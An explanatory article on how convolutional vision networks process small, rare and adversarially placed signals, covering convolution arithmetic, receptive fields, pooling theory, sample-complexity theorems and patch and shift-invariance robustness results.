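# How convolutional vision models handle small, rare and adversarially placed signals

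## How convolutional networks process an image, and what counts as a small signal

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the whole image and records how strongly each part matches each filter. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) traces the design from character recognition in the 1990s to its wide adoption after 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the best earlier systems in the ImageNet image classification challenge.

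The design has an inductive bias, an assumption built into the architecture before any training. It assumes that the patterns that matter are local and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in the image. This works well for ordinary photographs. Patterns are harder to handle when they cover very few pixels, when they rarely appear in the training data, or when someone has added them to the image to cause an error.

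According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), transformers, which relate distant parts of an image through attention, have increasingly replaced convolutional models for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters. Convolutional models remain common on small devices and in factories. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of real-time object detectors that relies on standard convolutions with some attention added. Its makers claim that the YOLO line is the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) benchmarks the same family on modest on-farm hardware for detecting deaths among farmed aquatic animals.

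ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks from 2022, is also used as a compact substitute for much larger transformers. *DINOv3* (2025) trained four ConvNeXt models, with 29 to 198 million parameters, to reproduce the features of a transformer with about 7 billion. The smallest needs roughly 5 billion operations to process a 256 × 256 pixel image, compared with 12 billion for the smallest transformer in the same release. *AdaDINO* (2026) builds a vision model for edge devices from ConvNeXt V2 blocks. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes convolutional networks as a strong and widely adopted baseline for industrial inspection, where defects are often small.

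### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has three numbers for each pixel. A filter in the first layer might cover 7×7 pixels in all three colours, which makes 147 weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of sums from all positions is a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 of them. The network usually then applies a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, before the next layer's filters run over the maps in the same way.

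A single unit connected to every pixel of the same photograph would need 150,528 weights, each tied to one position. The convolutional layer needs only 147 per filter because it applies the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing.

The filter need not stop at every pixel. Its stride is the number of pixels between neighbouring positions. If the input is i pixels wide, the filter k wide and the stride s, and the network adds p zeros at each edge, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

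o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With i = 224, k = 7, p = 3 and s = 2, the map is 112 wide. Local pooling shrinks it further by replacing each small window with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). A 2×2 window with stride 2 leaves a map 56 wide.

Several such reductions might leave a 7×7 grid. Each of its 49 positions holds a list of numbers, called a local feature, with one number per filter in the last convolutional layer. Global pooling then combines the 49 lists into one, again by taking the maximum or mean for each filter. A final layer, the classifier, turns that list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the image's label.

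Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard* that, with a global mean, averaging the features and then classifying gives the same scores as classifying each local feature and then averaging the results. In the example, the score for "dog" is the mean of 49 local scores for "dog". A dog that affects only one position therefore has little effect on the mean unless its local score is very large, because that score has a weight of one forty-ninth. An attacker can exploit this by producing one enormous local score.

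### Shifts, skipped positions and edges

Weight sharing has a precise consequence for objects that move. In one dimension, with a filter of width 2k + 1, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write convolution as

y(t) = Σ f(j) · x(t − j), summed over j from −k to k,

where x is the input signal, f the filter and y the output. Let the filter be (1, 2, 1), and let the signal be a single spike of height 3 in a row of eight positions.

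| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal moved right by three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The output moves by exactly as much as the spike did. This is translation equivariance. Because f does not depend on t, replacing x(t) with x(t − a) turns y(t) into y(t − a). Global pooling then discards the position. The maximum is 6 and the mean is 1.5 in both rows, so a classifier that receives only one of those numbers gives the same answer for both. This unchanged prediction under a shifted input is shift invariance.

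A locally connected network uses small filters, as a convolutional network does, but learns separate weights for each position, so it can detect the spike at position 3 and miss it at position 6. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares simple one-layer networks with k hidden units on an image of k patches with d numbers each. The fully connected network has k²d connection weights, the locally connected one has kd and the convolutional one has only d.

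Exact equivariance needs a stride of one. If the network keeps only the odd positions of the output in the table, the first signal leaves 0, 6, 0, 0. When the spike moves one place to the right, the odd positions hold 0, 3, 3, 0, so the maximum halves although the pattern is the same. This distortion is called aliasing, and it happens because the network subsamples the feature map too coarsely for its fine detail. A shift of two places, a whole stride, would not have distorted the output. The usual argument for local pooling is that it absorbs some small shifts, but a pooling layer with a stride above one also subsamples.

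The image border causes a different failure. A filter centred on an outermost pixel overhangs the edge, and networks commonly fill the missing places with zeros (zero padding). For example, a filter that copies each value one place to the right, y(t) = x(t − 1), moves a spike at position 3 to position 4. But if the output ends at position 8, a spike at position 8 is lost and the output's maximum drops to zero. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with one 5×5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling to tell whether an identical patch lay at the top left or the bottom right of an image. The network classified every case correctly, whereas a shift-invariant network could only have guessed.

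In deeper networks the effect reaches far from the border. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still classify location 128 pixels from the border. Every pixel in a 224-pixel-wide photograph is within 112 pixels of a border, so the effect can reach the whole image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding adds more position information than reflecting, repeating or wrapping the border pixels. A convolutional network's response is therefore only approximately independent of an object's position, and the size of the deviation has to be measured for each model.

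### How much of the image one feature depends on

The receptive field of a feature is the region of the input that can affect it. One layer of 3×3 filters gives a field of 3×3 pixels, two layers give 5×5, and n layers at stride one give a square 2n + 1 pixels wide. Strides above one make the field grow much faster. Xiang and colleagues put the field of each final local feature at 483×483 pixels in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in many robustness experiments. That is more than twice the width of the photograph in the example.

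Most of that area has little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by how much a feature changes when one input pixel changes slightly. A pixel near the centre of the field reaches the feature by many routes through the layers, and a pixel at the rim by very few. With filters two pixels wide in one dimension, ten layers give the central pixel 252 routes and the outermost pixel one. If all weights are equal, influence follows a bell curve with standard deviation

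√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

for n layers of filters of width k. With 3×3 filters, going from 20 layers to 80 widens the nominal field from 41 pixels to 161, while the standard deviation only doubles, from about 3.7 pixels to 7.3. The nominal size grows in step with depth and the effective size with its square root.

The derivation assumes equal or random weights and, in its cleanest form, no nonlinear steps, and trained networks partly depart from it. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, Luo and colleagues found a nominal field of 505×505 pixels and an effective one about 100 pixels across before training. Training enlarged the effective field to about 150 pixels across, which is still only about 7% of the nominal area. Designers have since tried to widen it, for example in *UniConvNet* (2025). Terminology varies, and *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields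 of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the nominal region.

The effective field better predicts which pixels usually drive a feature. But a proof that some change cannot alter a feature has to use the nominal field, because an attacker may pick pixel values extreme enough to alter the feature even through a weak connection.

### Small, rare and adversarially placed

Lahoti and colleagues define the signal as the local pattern that determines an image's label, such as the cat in a picture labelled "cat", and call everything else noise. Small, rare and adversarially placed signals are often conflated in discussions of robustness, but a signal can have any one of these properties without the others.

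A signal is small when it covers few pixels. The usual measure is the object-to-image ratio, the area of the object divided by the area of the image. An 8×8-pixel object in the 224×224-pixel photograph has a ratio of 0.13%. Moving the camera closer raises the ratio, so the same object can be small in one picture and not in another.

A signal is rare if it appears in few training examples, whatever its size in the image. A type of vehicle with only three examples in the training set is rare even if it fills the frame, and enlarging it would not help. Distant pedestrians may be tiny but appear thousands of times.

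An adversarially placed signal is one whose content or position somebody has chosen to cause an error. It may be large or small, and it need not be rare, since the defender may have trained on thousands like it. A model's average accuracy on natural images, even those of small objects, is weak evidence of how it will handle the pattern and position most likely to make it fail.

Benchmarks already measure performance on small and rare objects separately. Jocher and colleagues report one score for small objects on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and another for rare categories on LVIS, which has many more classes. But their work also shows one way that being small can have an effect similar to being rare. Their detector makes predictions at grid points 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, and the usual training rule assigns an object only to grid points inside its box. A box 6 pixels wide can fall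 between two points 8 pixels apart. The object is then in the data set but contributes nothing to learning what it looks like or where it is.

The proposed remedy treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when choosing grid points. In a test on the previous YOLO generation, this raised the small-object score from 29.0 to 29.6. Treating such sides as 8 pixels long lowered the score to 27.7, a larger change than the gain, so the gain is weak evidence that the remedy works. The gap in the training rule follows from geometry and does not depend on that score.

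### What a patch attacker may change

Claims about adversarial signals need a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker may do. For patches, Xiang and colleagues define the set of images that an attacker can make from a clean image x as

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″.

Here p is a mask with the value 1 inside one connected region and 0 elsewhere, x″ is any image, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker can set every pixel inside the region freely but can't change any outside it. The region, usually a square, can lie anywhere, even on top of the object, and the defender knows only an upper limit on its size. The attack succeeds if the model's label for x′ is wrong. A square patch covering 3% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph is about 39 pixels on a side.

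Much of the earlier research on adversarial examples set a different limit. In a common version the attacker may alter every pixel in the image, but none by more than a small amount ε:

|x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel.

An image changed within the ε limit can look identical to the original, whereas a patch is often in plain view. A patch that turns black pixels white breaks the ε limit, and a faint change across the whole frame breaks the patch model's limit on the region, so a defence against one attack isn't guaranteed to work against the other. The patch model is also closer to what a person can do with a printer, since a sticker covers part of an object while a faint change would have to cover all of it.

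The two limits affect a convolutional network differently. A faint change enters every feature's receptive field at low strength, while a patch enters at full strength but only reaches the receptive fields that overlap it. This limited overlap protects a network whose features each depend on a small region, but it does little for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues note that even a small patch lies inside the receptive fields of most of ResNet-50's local features.

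## Theorems on finding a signal that can appear anywhere

Lahoti and colleagues wanted to work out how much locality and weight sharing reduce the number of training images a network needs. They compared their one-layer convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks on the Dynamic Signal Distribution, an artificial task simple enough for proofs.

### A signal in one of k patches

An image in this task consists of k patches with d numbers each. The signal w* is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the network does not start out with it. Each image comes from a random choice of patch i and of label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

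x = y·μᵢ + σε.

Here μᵢ is an image with w* in patch i and zeros elsewhere, and ε adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the image, including the signal patch. The two classes therefore contain the same pattern with opposite signs, like a light spot and a dark one, and the pattern's position carries no information about the label. The signal fills one of k patches, so k = 100 corresponds to an object-to-image ratio of 1%.

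Lahoti and colleagues chose this task because earlier proofs used labels with little resemblance to vision. In one of them, the label depended on whether the first half of the inputs had a larger sum of squares than the second half, so the task involved no local object that could appear in different places.

Their measure is sample complexity, the smallest number of training images needed to bring the expected squared error below a fixed constant. The last column of the table uses k = 100 and d = 25 and omits the noise factor σ², constants and logarithms.

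| Network | Training images needed | k = 100, d = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most about σ²(k + d) | 125 |
| Locally connected | at least about σ²kd | 2,500 |
| Locally connected | at most about σ²k(k + d) | 12,500 |
| Fully connected | at least about σ²k²d | 250,000 |

A proof that one network needs fewer images than another must compare an upper bound on the number the better network needs with a lower bound on the number the worse one needs. These bounds are 125 and 2,500 for weight sharing, and 12,500 and 250,000 for locality, a factor of 20 in both cases. In general the factor is kd/(k + d), which is always less than both k and d. For a patch of 25 numbers, the proven advantage of each property therefore stays below 25 however large the image becomes.

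These figures illustrate how the number of images needed grows and are not forecasts. The formal theorems hold for large k and d, and they require σ to shrink about as fast as 1/√k or faster. If σ² is 1/k, the 125, 2,500 and 250,000 in the table fall to 1.25, 25 and 2,500. The formal versions of both lower bounds also include a floor of 40k images, which is 4,000 here and hides the difference between the locally and fully connected networks at this size. The noise condition also means that the noise in each pixel must shrink as the signal's share of the image shrinks, so the theorems don't cover ever smaller objects against equally noisy backgrounds.

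### Where each factor of k comes from

The factor d is the cost of estimating d unknown numbers from noisy copies.

With 2,500 training images and 100 patches, the signal falls in any given patch about 25 times, and in a locally connected network only those 25 images help that patch's filter learn it. The network has to learn the same 25 numbers separately for each patch, which multiplies the number of training images it needs by k, the number of patches. In a convolutional network, every image helps train the one shared filter, so the filter learns from all 2,500 images even though the signal is rare at each position.

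A fully connected network has to solve the same hundred problems, but each is harder. Its hidden units connect to all 2,500 numbers in the image, and nothing in the architecture groups the 25 that make up a patch. Each problem therefore requires estimating a direction in kd dimensions instead of d, so the total for all k problems is k²d.

In principle, a fully connected network could discover the patches from the data, because it can represent any convolutional network by setting most weights to zero and repeating the others. A training algorithm designed to set the weights this way would need no more images than a convolutional network. Lahoti and colleagues therefore prove their lower bounds only for equivariant algorithms, whose results stay the same when one rotates the data in a certain way.

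Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, has this property if the starting weights are Gaussian. If we apply one fixed rotation to all the images, mixing pixels from every patch, and rotate the starting weights to match, every hidden unit gives the same output as before and every gradient rotates with the data. Gaussian weights are equally likely in any rotation, so the network learns the scrambled images exactly as well as the originals. The scrambled signal is no longer local, so the network cannot have gained anything from locality in the original images.

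For a locally connected network, the matching symmetry only allows a separate rotation inside each patch. These rotations keep the signal local but make it look different in every patch, so the network gains nothing from the signal being the same everywhere. A convolutional network has the symmetry only when the rotation is identical in all patches, which keeps the signal both local and the same everywhere. Adam, a popular training method, scales the step for each weight separately, so it lacks this symmetry under rotation and the lower bounds do not apply to it directly.

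The k term in the convolutional bound has no such explanation. Learning one filter of d numbers should take about d samples, but the bound is k + d. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, and suggest that an efficient algorithm may really need those additional samples.

### How a threshold filters out noise

The networks in these proofs add up the responses of all their hidden units, so noise from 99 irrelevant patches could drown out the signal. To prevent this, each unit applies a soft threshold to its response r:

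φ(r) = ReLU(r − b) − ReLU(−r − b).

Responses between −b and b become zero, and all others move towards zero by b. With b = 0.3, responses of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.0 become 0, 0 and 0.7.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and a convolutional filter matches w* exactly. In a positive image, the signal patch gives a response of about 1. Without a threshold, the noise from 100 patches adds up to a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the signal, and the total has the wrong sign in about 16% of images. With a threshold of b = 0.3, the signal still contributes about 0.7, but a background patch contributes only if its noise exceeds three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.27%. About three quarters of images contain no such patch, and in the rest the noise usually exceeds the threshold by a few hundredths.

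The threshold b can separate signal from noise only once the filter resembles the signal. Lahoti and colleagues therefore train in two steps, using half of the images for each. In the first step b is zero, so all the noise gets through, and the gradient turns the filter slightly towards the signal. They then raise b to suppress the background patches and take a second, much more accurate step. In the proof for locally connected networks, the cosine of the angle between filter and signal reaches at least 0.96 with high probability, where 1 would be a perfect match. They set the thresholds in advance instead of training them, so it remains open whether ordinary training would find suitable values.

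### When the pattern stays in one place

Weight sharing reduces the number of training images needed in this task because the signal's position varies between images. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) studied a task in which the signal's position is fixed. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on k consecutive values. These values are in the same position in every example, but the network has to discover where. In this k-pattern task, k is the length of the pattern, not the number of patches.

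Gradient descent can provably train a convolutional network on this task using numbers of units and steps that grow polynomially in n and 2ᵏ. If k is about log₂ n, then 2ᵏ is about n, so both numbers are polynomial in n. The filters start with random weights of ±1/k and a constant term of 1/k − 1, so a filter responds only when all k values beneath it match the signs of its weights. With enough random filters, some will detect each possible pattern. The output layer then learns which filters matter and at which position, while the filters hardly change.

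This argument does not require the filters at different positions to be the same. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz point out that a locally connected network has the same guarantee, so weight sharing gives no benefit. The filters at the right position receive the relevant values in every example, whereas in the Dynamic Signal Distribution a given patch contains the signal in only one image in k.

The output layer of the k-pattern network also has separate weights for each position, whereas the convolutional network of Lahoti and colleagues sums all positions with equal weight. An equal-weight sum suits a moving signal but would fail on the k-pattern task. The same k values can occur by chance elsewhere in the string, where they don't affect the label, and the sum cannot distinguish those occurrences from the one that does.

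Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that fully connected networks fail for computational reasons when the label is the product of the k relevant values. At the start of training, a fully connected network treats k consecutive values the same as any other set of k values. With n = 1,024 and k = 10 there are about 3 × 10²³ such sets, and the bound on the gradient is inversely proportional to this number. If the network has a million units and none has an output above 1, the expected squared size of the first gradient for the output weights is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so training barely moves the network from its starting point. Lahoti and colleagues object that this is not a lower bound on the number of examples, since it depends on the gradient being too small for a machine of finite precision.

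Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks with two, four and six layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The convolutional networks were clearly more accurate at any given number of parameters, so having fewer parameters can't explain their advantage. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that locality is the main advantage of convolution. Their theorem cannot settle how much weight sharing adds in photographs, because objects appear at different positions from one photograph to another. In Lahoti and colleagues' bounds for a signal whose position varies, weight sharing contributes as large a factor as locality.

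### What the maximum and the average preserve

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* (2010), Boureau, Ponce and LeCun analysed max and average pooling with a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0) in each of P cells. The feature is present in each cell with probability α, independently of the other cells. They concede that this independence is false for real images, where neighbouring cells resemble each other.

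A single cell has mean α. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, its variance is α − α², or α(1 − α). Averaging P independent cells keeps the mean and divides the variance by P:

mean of the average = α, variance = α(1 − α)/P.

The maximum is 0 only if all P cells are inactive, which has probability (1 − α)ᴾ. Otherwise it is 1, so

mean of the maximum = 1 − (1 − α)ᴾ, variance = [1 − (1 − α)ᴾ](1 − α)ᴾ.

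Suppose the feature is more frequent in one class of images than in the other. A wide gap between the class means is of little use if the values within each class vary just as widely, so Boureau and colleagues divide the gap by the sum of the two standard deviations. The table gives this separation for several cases, calculated from the formulas above.

| Probability α in the two classes | Cells P | Mean of the maximum | Separation, maximum | Separation, average |
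|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 1,000 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 | 7.11 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.63 and 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.00 and 0.63 | 0.75 | 2.16 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 300 | 0.95 and 0.03 | 2.39 | 1.57 |

With the common feature, the maximum over 1,000 cells is useless because it saturates, meaning that it is 1 for practically every image in both classes. Even in the class where the feature is less frequent, the probability that an image has no active cell is about 10⁻⁹⁷. The average still separates the classes clearly, with means of 0.4 and 0.2 and standard deviations of about 0.015 and 0.013. Max pooling would need much smaller groups for such a feature, since the gap between the class means of the maximum is widest at about three cells, where they are 0.78 and 0.49.

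For the rare feature, max pooling has almost no advantage over average pooling. The gap between the class means is about 600 times larger for the maximum (0.54) than for the average (0.0009), but the maximum also varies much more. It is either 0 or 1 in any single image, so its standard deviations in the two classes are 0.48 and 0.29, compared with 0.0010 and 0.0003 for the average. Once this spread is included, the separation is 0.69 for the maximum and 0.68 for the average.

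The maximum's wider gap can still matter if something else disturbs the pooled value, a possibility the binary model leaves out. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the pooled value would cut the average's separation from 0.68 to about 0.04 but leave the maximum's at 0.69.

Max pooling clearly outperforms average pooling when the feature is rare in both classes but far rarer in one of them. In the last row of the table, a pool of 300 cells catches the feature in 95% of images from one class and only 3% from the other. Boureau and colleagues identify 1/α as the pool size around which the maximum begins to saturate. Here that is 100 cells for one class and 10,000 for the other, and a pool between those sizes works well. For the feature with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0001, enlarging the pool to 10,000 cells saturates the maximum in the first class, and the average becomes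 nearly three times as good as the maximum. The average keeps improving in proportion to √P as the pool grows, while the maximum works best at a pool size that depends on how rare the feature is.

Boureau and colleagues tested these predictions on photographs, using a system that matched each small region to one of 256 reference patterns. On a set of 15 scene types, the accuracy of average pooling fell from 69.8% to 66.3% when they reduced the pool from 1,024 cells to 256. Max pooling did best at the intermediate size of 512 cells, with 64.8%, which gives some support to the prediction that it has a best pool size. A compromise that inserts the measured average α into the formula 1 − (1 − α)ᴾ beat both methods, reaching 72.6% with P = 256. On Caltech-101, a set of 101 object categories, the compromise reached 42.0%, while neither plain method exceeded 33%. However, the features came from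 a hand-designed descriptor, and a trained network can adapt its filters to the pooling that follows, so pooling on tiny objects needs to be measured in trained networks.

### Training a network with max pooling

*An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2020) proves that gradient descent can train filters to detect a pattern at any position. Each image contains one pattern that determines its label, placed at random. Spurious patterns, which appear in both classes, fill all the other positions. The patterns are orthogonal, and there is no noise. The network takes the maximum response of each filter over all positions and combines these maxima in a weighted sum.

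The VC dimension of such a network, the size of the largest set of images that it can label in every possible way, is at least 2^(d/2 − 1) when an image has d/2 patches of d values each. For d = 40, the network can therefore memorise any labelling of some set of 524,288 images, and a training method that only fits the training data could do very badly on new images. But Brutzkus and Globerson show that gradient descent, applied first to the filters and then to the output weights, reaches zero training loss and a test error of order √(d/m) after training on m images. The number of images needed for a given test error grows only linearly with d and doesn't depend on the number of filters or patches.

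The proof depends on the roughly one in 2d random filters that initially respond more strongly to the positive pattern than to any spurious one and also have a positive output weight. In positive images, max pooling passes on only these filters' responses to the positive pattern, so each training step strengthens the match. The same happens with the negative pattern, while the responses of all other filters stay within a fixed bound. The output layer can then separate the classes easily.

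The absence of noise helps to explain why this result does not depend on the number of patches, while the bound of Lahoti and colleagues does. If an image already contains a spurious pattern, another copy of it cannot raise the maximum response. With Gaussian noise, every additional patch could raise it. The largest of 100 standard Gaussian values is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9.

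The theorem also requires more than 8d³ filters, or 64,000 for d = 20. Brutzkus and Globerson's experiments with d = 20 used only 500 filters and trained both layers together, so the good results suggest that the effect extends beyond the conditions of the proof. The max-pooling network made fewer errors than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters, and increasing the number of patches hurt the fully connected network much more. The max-pooling network also did better on images of four handwritten digits, in which a three or a five determined the label and the other digits were distractors.

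This advantage over fully connected networks is an experimental finding. Brutzkus and Globerson have only an upper bound on the number of images those networks need, and it grows at best with the square of the number of patches. The networks might need fewer images than that, and Brutzkus and Globerson leave a lower bound to future work. Lahoti and colleagues prove a lower bound for fully connected networks, but it applies to their own noisy task, and the network they compare against uses a threshold and a sum instead of the maximum.

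Many newer image models have little or no max pooling. In *Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks*, Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2023) asked whether ReLU layers can replace it. A ReLU layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and a deep network could repeat this step pair by pair. Matoba and colleagues prove that, in one sense, ReLU units cannot replicate max pooling. For the approximations they analyse, the error can become exponentially small in the size of the pooling window, but only if the approximation's width grows exponentially.

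Matoba and colleagues note that newer models do well without max pooling. They infer that natural images seldom contain inputs where one value far exceeds the rest, which are the inputs on which max pooling behaves distinctively. This is plausible for typical photographs, but the models' performance is weaker evidence about small and rare signals, because these may have little effect on average accuracy.

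### Several layers, and an attacker

The guarantees for trained networks all concern a single layer of filters. In the Dynamic Signal Distribution and in the task of Brutzkus and Globerson, each filter covers exactly one patch, so the signal never straddles two filter positions, though it often does in a real network. The proofs also leave out the repeated subsampling that causes aliasing. Brutzkus and Globerson list overlapping filters and repeated pooling as open problems, and Lahoti and colleagues leave images with several signals to future work.

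The guarantees also bound only the average error over randomly generated images, so they don't protect against an image chosen by an attacker. Suppose the filter from the noise example has a threshold of 0.3 and the signal in a positive image contributes 0.7. If an attacker writes −5w* into any background patch, the response there is −5, which the threshold shrinks to −4.7. The total becomes −4.0 and the label flips. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would practically never produce such a patch, so the image has almost no effect on the average error that the theorem bounds.

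In the binary model of Boureau and colleagues, falsifying one cell among 1,000 changes the output of average pooling by 0.001, but it can change the output of max pooling from 0 to 1, as a genuine rare feature would.

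## Theorems on invariance and sensitivity, and their tests

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) showed that a shift-invariant classifier can fail when an attacker spreads an extremely faint change over the whole image, as well as when the attacker produces one large response in the background. The paper's basic example has two training images.

### One dot on a grey background

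One class contains only an image of a white dot on grey, and the other only an image of a black dot on grey. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let each image have d pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, so we can assume their squares add up to 1.

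If the dot always lies at the same pixel, the classifier can give that pixel a weight of 1 and all others 0. The two images then have totals of 1 and −1, so the full margin, the gap between the classes across the decision boundary, is 2. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the dot grey, a change of 1, or half the margin. Distances here are L2, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

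Now suppose the label must stay the same wherever the dot lies. Singla and colleagues use circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A white dot at pixel i has a total of wᵢ, the weight of that pixel, so every weight must be positive, and the dot on the smallest weight is the easiest to attack. The squares of the d weights add up to 1, so the smallest weight is at most 1/√d, which it reaches only when all the weights are equal. The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore measures mean brightness, and its full margin is 2/√d.

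| Image | Full margin, fixed dot | Full margin, any position | Change to every pixel that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 2 | 0.071 | 0.0013 |
| 224×224 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

In the smaller image, the attacker need only darken every pixel by about a sixth of a grey level on the usual 256-level scale. If the file format allows only whole levels, darkening 128 pixels by one level each is enough. The dot remains plainly white in both cases.

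The same holds for any pair of classes. Averaging an image over all its circular shifts sets every pixel to the image's mean brightness, so a linear classifier's average total over the shifted copies depends only on that brightness. A linear classifier that puts all copies of one image on one side and all copies of another on the other must also separate these averages. The two classes must therefore differ in mean brightness, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate a cat picture from a dog picture that is equally bright on average. The full margin is √d times the gap between the two classes' closest means.

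Linearity reduces robustness here more than shift invariance does. A nonlinear shift-invariant classifier can add the largest pixel value to the smallest, giving 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one at any position. Global max pooling can compute this sum from two one-pixel filters with weights 1 and −1. The smallest attack lowers the white dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5, an L2 distance of 0.71 regardless of image size. No classifier that labels every shift correctly can guarantee a larger distance, because a white dot and a black dot at different pixels are only √2 apart. Shift invariance alone therefore cuts the attack distance from 1 to 0.71, and it falls to 1/√d only because the classifier is also linear.

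### What the kernel argument adds

The theorem matters for neural networks only if training finds the fragile linear solution rather than a better one. Singla and colleagues answer this question for very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel, a function k(z, x) that measures how strongly a training step on image x changes the network's output for image z. As the width grows towards infinity, training on squared error barely changes the individual weights, and the trained network's output for z becomes a weighted sum of k(z, x) over the training images x.

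The dot images are x and −x. By symmetry their weights in the sum are equal and opposite, so the output is proportional to

k(z, x) − k(z, −x).

For a fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer, the nonlinear parts of the two terms cancel and leave 2z·x, where z·x is the sum of the two images' pixel-by-pixel products. The network therefore responds only to the dot's pixel, and the attacker's distance stays at 1.

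For a convolutional network with global average pooling, the kernel averages over every pairing of a patch in z with a patch in x. The difference is then a constant times (sum of all pixels in z) × (sum of all pixels in x). It again depends on x only through its mean brightness, so the attacker's distance shrinks to 1/√d.

The networks in this theorem have no constant terms, so their units cannot have thresholds like those of Lahoti and colleagues. A threshold of 0.3 on each pixel would help, because a faint change to the background would then add nothing and the attacker would have to dim the dot itself by 0.7. The theorem also excludes images with a mean of zero, such as a white dot beside a black one. A convolutional network of this kind gives such an image and its negative the same score, so it can't learn to distinguish them.

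Singla and colleagues also trained ordinary finite-width networks, which did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, on the dots. On average, the attack had to move the input a distance close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one. Training can therefore arrive at the fragile solution in practice.

### Tests on real images

For real data, Singla and colleagues attacked networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and reduces the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. They ran it for 10 steps from one random starting point, with limits on the L2 distance and on the change to any single pixel. They also measured shift consistency, the percentage of cases in which the predicted label stays the same after a random shift.

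Fully connected and convolutional networks were about equally accurate on clean images from MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, and from a similar collection of clothing pictures. The fully connected networks had a shift consistency of only 16% to 21%, and they withstood the attacks better, especially the strong ones.

The padding experiment comes closest to a controlled test. Every network had 1,000 filters of 28×28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Without padding, a filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Circular padding extends the image with pixels from the opposite edge, so the same filters can take more positions.

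| Padding in pixels | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency | 18.06% | 15.13% | 29.83% | 38.40% | 71.45% | 97.80% |

The networks with higher consistency were less robust. Since the number and size of the filters never changed, this is much better evidence than a comparison between unrelated architectures. But padding also increases the number of positions over which the network averages, from 1 to several hundred. In the dot example, averaging lets a faint change add up, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of invariance and averaging. Repeating it with max pooling would help separate them.

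The larger networks gave the same ordering. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images and less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, all the ResNets had a consistency above 75%, compared with 35% for AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, and 29% for a fully connected network with sparse weights. AlexNet and the sparse network were less accurate on clean images but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78%, while the other convolutional networks exceeded 85%. AlexNet was again clearly more robust.

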